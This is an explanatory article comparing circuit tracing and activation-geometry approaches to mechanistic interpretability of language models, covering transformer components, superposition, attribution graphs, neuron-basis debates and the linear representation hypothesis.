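# Circuits and activation geometry as explanations of language-model behaviour

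## What circuits and activation geometry are

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its developers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's weights, so nobody writes down the method the finished model uses to add two numbers or refuse a request. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover such methods from the network's internals. Researchers explain behaviour in two main ways. Circuit-level analysis identifies which parts of the model compute what, and how they pass results to one another. Activation-geometry analysis treats the lists of numbers that the model produces inside a layer as points in space, and explains behaviour by their directions, distances and curves. Both kinds of analysis study the same network and often the same numbers. Researchers disagree about which one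 explains the model's behaviour, and about whether they compete at all.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Even a space can change how a word is split. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name "Ralph", which is one token when a space comes before it and two ("R" and "alph") when it starts a paragraph. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding, and a stack of layers then changes the vector at each position. The numbers that a network computes for a particular input are its activations, and a list of them taken from one place in the network is an activation vector. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training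 ends.

The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers at each position. After the last layer, a matrix turns those numbers into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The scores at the last position determine the next token. Information in these models flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole input.

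The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and nothing else happens to it along the way. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(a_k + m_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the vectors that the two kinds of parts in layer $k$ add. A part "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole stream, and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore little reason to expect any individual coordinate of the stream, such as the 17th number, to mean anything by itself.

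One of the two kinds of parts is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a list of numbers, typically four times as long, whose entries are called neurons. It then passes each neuron through a nonlinear function; the classic choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A second matrix brings the result back to the width of the stream. Because the nonlinear function acts on neurons one at a time, the axes are special here in a way they are not in the stream, and it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to.

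Attention heads are the other kind, and they move information between positions. Each head has separate weights for determining where it attends and what it copies. The QK (query and key) matrices produce a query from the current position and a key from each position the head could attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position gets. The OV (output and value) matrices determine what the head copies from there and how it writes the copy into the stream. In small models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that handle the "Ralph" problem. At the fragment "R", such a head attends back to an earlier whole "Ralph" (the QK part) and then raises the score of "alph" (the OV part). Each head uses only a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to the same stream without interfering with each other.

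### Features and the shapes they form

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that researchers take the model to represent, such as "this text is in French" or "the subject is plural". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts something as a feature only if it also has a causal effect on what the model does, which is stricter than much everyday usage. Most work assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. Under this assumption, the further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present, and a vector that carries several features is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The survey treats this assumption as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

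A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs many more features than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that models fit in the extra features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this effect by training a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored extra ones, but they interfered with each other, so that one active feature looked like a slight activation of others. The hypothesis would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Superposition also makes circuits harder to read from the weights,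 because interference produces stray connections. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these connections a central obstacle to moving from explanations of one example to explanations of the whole model.

Researchers separate superposed features by training a feature dictionary, a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time, that combine to reconstruct the activation vector. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one place in the model. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, and a crosscoder covers several layers at once. These reconstructions are imperfect. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that when reconstructions from a dictionary with 16 million entries replaced activations inside GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one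 trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Some structure needs more than one direction to describe. A subspace is a flat region spanned by a few directions, like an endless sheet of paper. A manifold is a curve or surface along which some quantity varies smoothly. A count from 1 to 100 might trace a curve, with 50 next to 51 and far from 90. The difference matters in practice because the midpoint between two points on a curve usually lies off the curve, while a subspace contains the midpoint between any two of its points.

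Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual first step in looking at such shapes. It finds the direction along which a cloud of activation vectors spreads most, then the direction at right angles to the first that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. The first two or three directions can be plotted. PCA cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions, so it cannot undo superposition, and the model may not use a direction even if the activations spread widely along it. In benchmarks that Barez and colleagues review, PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and at steering, though it beat sparse autoencoders in some tests of where information is located.

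### Circuits

A circuit is a part of the model's computational graph that carries out a particular computation. Its nodes can be attention heads, MLPs or features, and an edge means that one node's output feeds into another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a circuit "connects features through components and residual paths".

The standard example is a circuit that continues a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, it predicts C. Elhage and colleagues worked out how this happens in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also carries information about B. At the second B, a head in the second layer attends to the position of C because it carries this information, and raises the score of C as the next token. The second head, called an induction head, could not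 do this without the first. Larger models have more complicated versions of this circuit.

A circuit can cover a whole task or a single prompt. To find a circuit for a task, researchers search over a dataset of examples. For a single prompt, they usually produce an attribution graph, a diagram of which features raised or lowered which others on the way to the output. Circuits are rarely complete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

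### Probes and interventions

Researchers repeatedly use four tools to gather evidence for both kinds of analysis. They use probes only to observe activations. The other three tools are interventions, in which researchers change an activation and measure how the output changes. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) describe this measurement as the output when the chosen piece has its natural value minus the output when it has some other value. The piece can be a neuron, a head, a whole layer's vector, or a direction or subspace that researchers must first find with a separate tool.

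A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a variable, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from activation vectors. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information in a form the probe can read, but later parts of the model may not use it. A powerful enough probe can also succeed by fitting noise, so careful studies train the same probe on random labels for comparison.

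Ablation removes a component or a single direction from the model's computation. To remove a direction, researchers subtract from each activation vector the part that lies along it. If the behaviour then breaks, it depended on something that was removed, though the ablation may have removed other information too. If the behaviour survives, the removed piece may still have contributed to it before the ablation, since another route through the model can compensate.

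Activation patching replaces an activation with one taken from another input. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the method as three runs. The first two use inputs that differ in the property of interest, and the third repeats one of them with an activation copied from the other. If the answer changes to match the other input's answer, that activation carries a difference that the output depends on, at least for those two inputs. The method doesn't show how the model computed the difference or whether other activations carry it too.

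Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, often the average activation for one behaviour minus the average for its opposite. A shift in behaviour shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the model relies on it without intervention. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector can disturb several features at once, or produce the desired result through a pathway the model does not normally use.

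### Two questions about the same numbers

Suppose a model's residual stream held only two numbers, and the model had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "the dogs near the tree". The embedding of the last word puts (0, 1) into the stream for "tree" and (0, −1) for "house". An early attention head attends to the subject and adds (1, 3) to the stream if the subject is plural and nothing if it is singular. A later neuron takes the stream's dot product with (2, 0), multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The higher the neuron's value, the higher the score of "are".

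| Phrase | Embedding of last word | Early head writes | Stream vector | Later neuron gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dog near the house | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 |
| the dog near the tree | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| the dogs near the house | (0, −1) | (1, 3) | (1, 2) | 2 |
| the dogs near the tree | (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 4) | 2 |

The vector (1, 4) can also be described by its position among the others. The four vectors form the corners of a narrow parallelogram, with the plural pair above and slightly to the right of the singular pair. PCA finds a single, nearly vertical direction that accounts for 98 per cent of the variance. A probe that uses only the second coordinate separates singular from plural perfectly, with a threshold of 1.5.

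The neuron's input, (1, 4), is the sum of (0, 1) from the embedding and (1, 3) from the head. The neuron's dot product with the embedding's vector is 0 and with the head's is 2, so the head alone is responsible for "are". Elhage and colleagues call such products of one part's output weights and a later part's input weights "virtual weights", because they act like a direct connection between the two parts.

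Neither answer can be worked out from the other. Setting the second number to zero in all four vectors removes 93 per cent of the variance but leaves the neuron's values unchanged. If the first number is set to zero instead, the neuron gets 0 every time, yet the probe on height still scores perfectly. Height is a by-product in this model, meaning that it is easy to see in the activations but the model does not use it for this behaviour. Successful steering also doesn't show that the model uses every part of the added vector, because adding (1, 3) to a singular phrase produces "are", but so does adding (1, −50).

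The circuit and the activation geometry can each change without the other. If two heads that each write (0.5, 1.5) replace the early head, every point stays where it was, but the circuit has an extra node. If every height shrinks to a tenth, in both the embeddings and the head's output, the virtual weights stay the same, but the direction of greatest spread turns from nearly vertical to nearly horizontal. A real transformer rescales the stream before each read, so this kind of stretch would affect its computation, though a rotation would not.

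Researchers draw different conclusions from this gap. Those who put circuits first hold that an explanation must identify which parts of the model computed the output and from what, and that a pattern among the activations is at most a clue to this. Sharkey and colleagues make a related criticism of feature dictionaries, which decompose the activations entering and leaving a mechanism but don't describe the mechanism itself. Their review also criticises dictionaries for ignoring how features are arranged. Those who put geometry first start from this second criticism, because the arrangement may explain why the model treats some things alike and others differently. Others hold that some parts of the model produce the geometry and later parts use it, so describing only the parts or only the geometry leaves out half of the computation.

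## The view that behaviour is explained by tracing the computation

Researchers who put circuits first want to know the steps by which the model turned an input into an output, and even an accurate description of one layer leaves these steps out.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) tests Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, on a medical case. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea, and had the model name the one other symptom most worth asking about. It answered "visual disturbances". The model could have reached this answer by associating words in the prompt with words that often appear near them. It could also have first inferred pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and then picked another of its signs.

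*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses this case to argue that a list of active features cannot show which of the two routes the model took, because that also requires knowing which features activate which others. Lindsey and colleagues traced these connections and found that they ran through the diagnosis. When they suppressed the features for the diagnosis, the model instead asked about decreased appetite, a sign of its alternative diagnosis of bile-duct and gallbladder disorders.

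*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind this study. It divides reverse engineering a network into four tasks: splitting the network into components, describing each component, working out how the components interact, and testing the result.

### From patching to tracing

Many early circuits in language models were made up of whole attention heads and MLPs, because the architecture already supplies them. Researchers guessed which heads a task depended on and tested the guess with activation patching. Later, programs automated the search by patching connections one at a time and keeping those that affected the output. Each patch takes a full run of the model, so researchers began to estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes.

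*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) criticises this family of methods for slow running times and approximation errors. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) faults them for treating a head as equally relevant at every position in the text, although it may matter at one word and not at the next.

Even a perfect search of this kind would locate the important components without explaining what they do, and a whole head or MLP plays many unrelated roles in different texts. Patching also doesn't give the connections weights that researchers can add up. Attribution graphs address both problems by using dictionary features as nodes and making the connections between them linear.

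### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues start by training a more readable stand-in for the model's MLPs. It is a cross-layer transcoder, a feature dictionary in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

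Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ is the list of feature activations at that layer, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ holds the directions the features read, and the decoder matrices $W_{dec}$ hold the vectors they write. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training pushes the estimate towards the MLP's real output and penalises having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

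Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original in half of the test cases. The test left out tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence.

This match is too loose to explain a particular answer, so the researchers adjust the replacement to each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the denominators it uses to rescale the stream, and hold both fixed in the replacement. They also add error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder's estimates and the MLPs' real outputs. The adjusted replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original model, but because these adjustments guarantee the match, it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

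With attention and rescaling frozen, everything between one feature's output and another feature's input is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation multiplied by a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{c_s,\,\ell \to c_t,\,\ell_t}^{\blacktriangledown}\; W_{enc,\,t}^{\ell_t}$$

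- $a_s$ is how strongly the source feature is active on this prompt, and $w_{s \to t}$ is its effect on the target per unit of activation.
- $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the source and the target, and $c_s$ and $c_t$ are their token positions.
- $W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is the vector that the source writes at layer $\ell$. The superscript $T$ turns it into a row, so that the whole product is a single number.
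- $W_{enc,\,t}^{\ell_t}$ is the direction that the target reads.
- $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is a matrix that links the stream at the source's position to the stream at the target's position. It adds up every route through the residual stream and the attention heads, with the MLP outputs, attention patterns and rescaling denominators held fixed. A step through a head multiplies the vector by the head's OV matrix and by the attention it pays.

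Suppose that a feature with activation 1 writes (1, 3), as the early head did in the toy model that chose between "is" and "are", and that a later feature at the same position reads (2, 0) directly from the stream. The weight is 2 and so is the edge. If the source's activation rises to 3, the edge grows to 6 while the weight stays at 2. The graph also has nodes for the token embeddings, the error terms and the possible output tokens. Adding up all the edges that arrive at a feature gives its total input before the threshold:

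$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges so that those arriving at each node sum to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, then $N^2$ contains the strengths of all two-step paths, $N^3$ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

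$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. This usually cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes, while a more generous one left 236.

Ameisen and colleagues then group the remaining features by hand into "supernodes". In another acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. All three have positive edges to the same later features, because all that matters there is that the word starts with D, so they treat the three as one unit.

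Finally, the researchers test the graph on the original model. They change a supernode's activations, often to the negative of their original values, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence or first inferred that the state is Texas. In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues built, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features both activate features that promote saying "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

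The researchers labelled and grouped the features before running any interventions. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the features for saying a capital but left the "Texas" features largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

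Lindsey and colleagues got more specific evidence by swapping features. They built a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found its "California" features. When they inhibited the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features, the model output "Sacramento". The later parts of the model therefore find the capital of whichever state is represented at the intermediate step. Similar swaps needed stronger interventions when the replacement was not a US state, which may mean that such features fit less naturally into this circuit.

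Some of the agreement between graph and intervention is automatic. The procedure holds the altered activations in place up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer must match the direct effects in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output. A researcher could also have made the swap without a graph, by comparing prompts to find directions for Texas and California. The graph adds predictions about the steps in between, for example that inhibiting the "Dallas" feature will not affect the "say a capital" feature.

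*ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues traced a very similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model. The model first retrieves the state and then its capital.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a January 2025 essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes a more general argument against studying layers one at a time. It says that when researchers apply methods such as PCA and sparse autoencoders to a single layer's activations, without looking at what the rest of the model does with them, they are likely to find features of the activations rather than features of the model. Features of the activations are patterns that describe the activations compactly, whereas features of the model are the units the model computes with. One way to define features of the model precisely is as the features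 that make the causal graph of the whole model as simple as possible.

They describe four ways the two kinds of features can differ. The simplest is that activations inherit patterns from the data. Suppose a model receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as unrelated, but in its training data the points $(x, y)$ always lie on a complicated curve. The curve will appear in the activations, and a researcher may mistake it for something the model has learned, although no part of the model uses it.

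A dictionary can also divide a space differently from the model. In the essay's example, a sparse autoencoder approximates a curve in ten dimensions with 500 features, each covering a small segment. The model might use only 100 directions, spaced coarsely along most of the curve and finely where the later computation needs precision. The activations alone would not show which division the later layers use.

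A related failure is that a sparse autoencoder can learn features for combinations of properties that the model uses separately. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four features will learn one for each combination, because the training objective rewards sparsity and only one feature then has to be active at a time. Separate features for colour and shape would require two active features.

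The last problem arises because models often need several neurons to compute one thing. For example, an MLP might approximate $x^2$ by a weighted sum of ten neurons' outputs. The next layer then depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of neuron activations, and not on the nine orthogonal to it. PCA or a sparse autoencoder will return various directions, probably none of which is the one for $x^2$. In this example, we could find the right direction from the output weights. That becomes much harder if 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons, because the groups of neurons must overlap. Each group's other nine directions may then even look meaningful, since the group is active on inputs related to its function.

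In the comments, several readers accepted the examples but disagreed with the title. One said that a layer's activations are a good place to start because they contain all the information the model needs for its prediction. Another argued that researchers can detect unused patterns by intervening on a feature and checking whether the output changes. The Apollo researchers agreed that this gives some evidence, but said it cannot distinguish the feature the model uses from a nearby direction.

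In the most interesting exchange, a commenter argued that learning the features "red square" and "red circle" instead of "red" does little harm, because their effects add up to the effect of "red". On this argument, researchers translate the model's computation into human concepts, and more than one translation can be correct. The reply was that the same defence would justify using raw neurons, which describe the activations without error. If researchers must consult the later computation to find out which features the model uses, they are no longer studying the layer in isolation.

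Another comment extended the argument to circuit tracing. If an MLP merely rotates a curve without using its shape, a transcoder trained on the MLP's inputs and outputs would still cut the curve into segments and map each segment to its rotated copy. The Apollo researchers agreed that ordinary transcoders and crosscoders have problems much like those of sparse autoencoders, although these methods use more information about the model. The nodes of an attribution graph can therefore also be features of the activations. The essay's examples are thought experiments, so they show that the two kinds of features can differ but not how often they do in real models. The Apollo researchers said their argument was not conclusive, which is why the title contains "may".

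### Circuits made of neurons

The Apollo researchers brought up raw neurons as an objection, but researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, have since argued in earnest that neurons are the right units. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) disputed the evidence for superposition that had turned much of the field towards feature dictionaries. Part of that evidence was a famous circuit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, which seemed to spread a car detector across neurons for dogs so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

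Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the new network's last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90 per cent of the poles had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one considers.

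In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert neuron activations to zero on each run, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

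They then traced the circuits around each neuron to find which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output. They grouped similar circuits into a small number of "modes" for each neuron. Most neurons had a single mode or one with far more causal effect than the others. AI agents ran experiments and wrote a short description of each neuron, and a separate model used these descriptions to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. Activations simulated from the descriptions also undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from ablating a neuron.

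The Goodfire approach still traces computation, but without the second model. Its nodes are neurons in the original network, so they certainly exist and there is no reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues had found in 2025 that transcoders did substantially better on all their measures than raw neurons with weak activations removed. The two groups studied different models and judged interpretability differently, so their findings do not directly contradict each other.

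Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, offer one reason why neurons may have seemed less interpretable than they are. Earlier work mostly described the texts that activate a neuron, whereas Shone and Dunlap examined what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" in response to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated if one looks only at the texts. In their samples, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer.

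The sparsity result needs more caution. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's test also left one always-active expert in each layer untouched. When those experts are counted, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Individual neurons may therefore be easy to describe even though the circuits they form grow with model size.

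### Where tracing falls short

A more basic difficulty is that circuits built from transcoder features leave out part of the computation. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. In a graph, the missing part appears as error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs or interpretation of their own. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not find out what led the model to refuse.

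Even if its error were small, the replacement might use a different mechanism from the original model. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version compressed this process into one early step. Ameisen and colleagues tested the match more broadly by making the same changes inside the replacement and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies then grew considerably from layer to layer, so long chains in a graph are less trustworthy than short ones.

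Freezing attention removes another part of the explanation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", an induction head can supply "Sally". An attribution graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes the new one, but not why the head attended to the earlier one. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War traces the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945, but leaves out how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

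The graphs also omit inactive features by default, though a feature's inactivity can help explain behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer a question. Explaining why the model invents an answer about an unfamiliar person requires knowing why these "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts with known and unknown names, but this method only works if one already suspects what to compare.

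Each graph covers one prompt, and its features may not appear in the graph for another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. In principle, the weights between features apply to every prompt, but stray connections from interference make them hard to read. The researchers avoided this problem for two-digit addition by keeping only the features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems. Most of the remaining connections then made sense, but few behaviours have such a clearly bounded set of inputs.

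Tracing a computation takes a lot of work and often fails. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from the successes. Anthropic supported the release of open-source tracing tools in 2025, and researchers have begun to automate the interpretation. *ADAG* groups and describes features automatically. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has a language model write variants of a prompt to see which features respond to which concepts. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards more immediate safety problems. The team made that decision based on what it judged worth the effort, and the decision is not evidence that the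 circuits are wrong.

A graph that makes sense to a reader is weak evidence by itself. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that many methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. An intervention that changes the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is less likely to succeed by chance, but it tests only a small part of the graph. Different circuits may also explain the same behaviour equally well. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that researchers still lack a clear account of what a circuit is.

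Researchers can also mislabel features. In the addition study, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that a feature detected sums ending in 5, when it actually detected a 6 and a 9 in the final digits. They noticed the mistake only because they could check the feature on every possible problem. They expect worse confusion with features for vaguer concepts, such as refusals, and suggest that the geometry of features might help to tell them apart. A later study of how a model decides where to break a line of text combined circuit analysis with geometric analysis.

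## The view that behaviour is explained by the geometry of activations

Researchers who put geometry first hold that whole populations of units carry a model's knowledge and behaviour, so it is natural to study how activation vectors are arranged and how they move as the model processes a text. They regard most of the nodes in an attribution graph, which has one for every piece of a computation, as detail. For example, if the vectors for the days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle, that could explain why a model treats Sunday and Monday as neighbours, whichever neurons and attention heads produce the arrangement.

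### From neuroscience to language models

The view comes from neuroscience. In 2021 David Barack and John Krakauer contrasted two ways of explaining cognition. The Sherringtonian view is named after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes. Its followers explain a mental process by tracing signals through specific neurons and their connections. The Hopfieldian view is named after John Hopfield, who showed how large networks of simple units can compute together. Its followers explain a mental process as movement within a representational space, where each point is a pattern of activity across a population of neurons, or as a transformation from one such space to another.

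Both sides accept that single neurons and populations matter, but they disagree about what comes first in an explanation. A window breaks because a fast, hard ball hits it, and the thrower's arm explains the ball's speed. To a Hopfieldian, a population's space explains the behaviour, and the brain's wiring, like the arm, explains why the population has that space.

Barack and Krakauer favoured the Hopfieldian view. One of their examples was a memory experiment in which the activity of monkeys' prefrontal neurons varied in fewer independent ways on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. The number of independent ways is a property of the population, not of any single neuron. A Sherringtonian could reply that the connections between the neurons produce that number.

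Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, brought the Hopfieldian view to language models. They identify circuit research with the Sherringtonian view and think it unlikely that circuits can fully explain neural networks, even in principle. Their main evidence is that networks with residual streams often keep working when researchers remove entire layers, which they consider incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. That conclusion seems too strong, because a circuit with parallel routes can also survive the loss of a layer. The circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced from "Dallas" to "Austin", for example, had two routes. Zou and colleagues also doubt that circuits are the most useful level of study. One could in principle derive human psychology from neurotransmitters, they argue, but that doesn't make it a good way to study psychology. They still want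 both kinds of research to continue.

In their basic method, researchers write a template that asks the model to consider the amount of some concept, such as honesty, in a text, and fill it with many texts. They record the activations and fit a linear model to them, usually with PCA, to get a direction for the concept. One test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest Llama 2 chat model scored 29.9 per cent with the standard scoring method and 59.2 per cent with a better one. Reading a truthfulness direction from its activations gave 66 to 70 per cent. The activations therefore contain information about the truth that the model's choices don't fully reflect.

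Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View*, applied the same ideas to prompts that make a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. They ran each question with and without an instruction such as "let's think step by step", subtracted one set of last-token activations from the other, and looked for a low-dimensional space in the differences. They describe reasoning as movement between such spaces and use the spaces to locate errors in the written steps. They leave to future work the attractors and state spaces that Hopfieldians use to describe how activity develops over time. Studies like this one have so far borrowed mainly the Hopfieldian account of representations, although Barack and Krakauer insisted that an explanation must also identify the transformations.

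### Concepts as directions

The simplest common assumption about the geometry is that features are directions, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes it as the most prominent proposal for unifying the field's methods. Much of its appeal goes back to word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Such patterns were unreliable even in word vectors. GloVe, a well-known set, solved 75 per cent of these analogies in one test but fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one.

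In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found that researchers use the hypothesis's name for several different claims. The strong version is that all features networks use are directions, and researchers have found counterexamples. The weak version, that some features are directions, is hard to refute because finding a feature that is not a direction does not contradict it. A causal version, from Park and colleagues, concerns pairs such as "king" and "queen" that differ in one concept. It requires that the differences within all such pairs lie in a shared subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues showed that a suitable way of measuring lengths and angles unifies these requirements, but their proof covers only the last layer. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a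 Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims, which differ in which representations count as the same.

To make the hypothesis testable, Lee and colleagues tie it to one model, one place in that model, one feature and one dataset $D$. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix $W$ and offset $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[L\left(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

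Here $h(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$, $y(x)$ is the true value of the feature, $L$ measures the error and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average error allowed. This condition only concerns whether the feature can be read from $h(x)$. For the model to count as using the feature, Lee and colleagues separately require that intervening on it produces the matching change in the output.

The accuracy of a linear probe can depend on which feature it is trained to detect. Probes trained on a model of the board game Othello told black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99 per cent.

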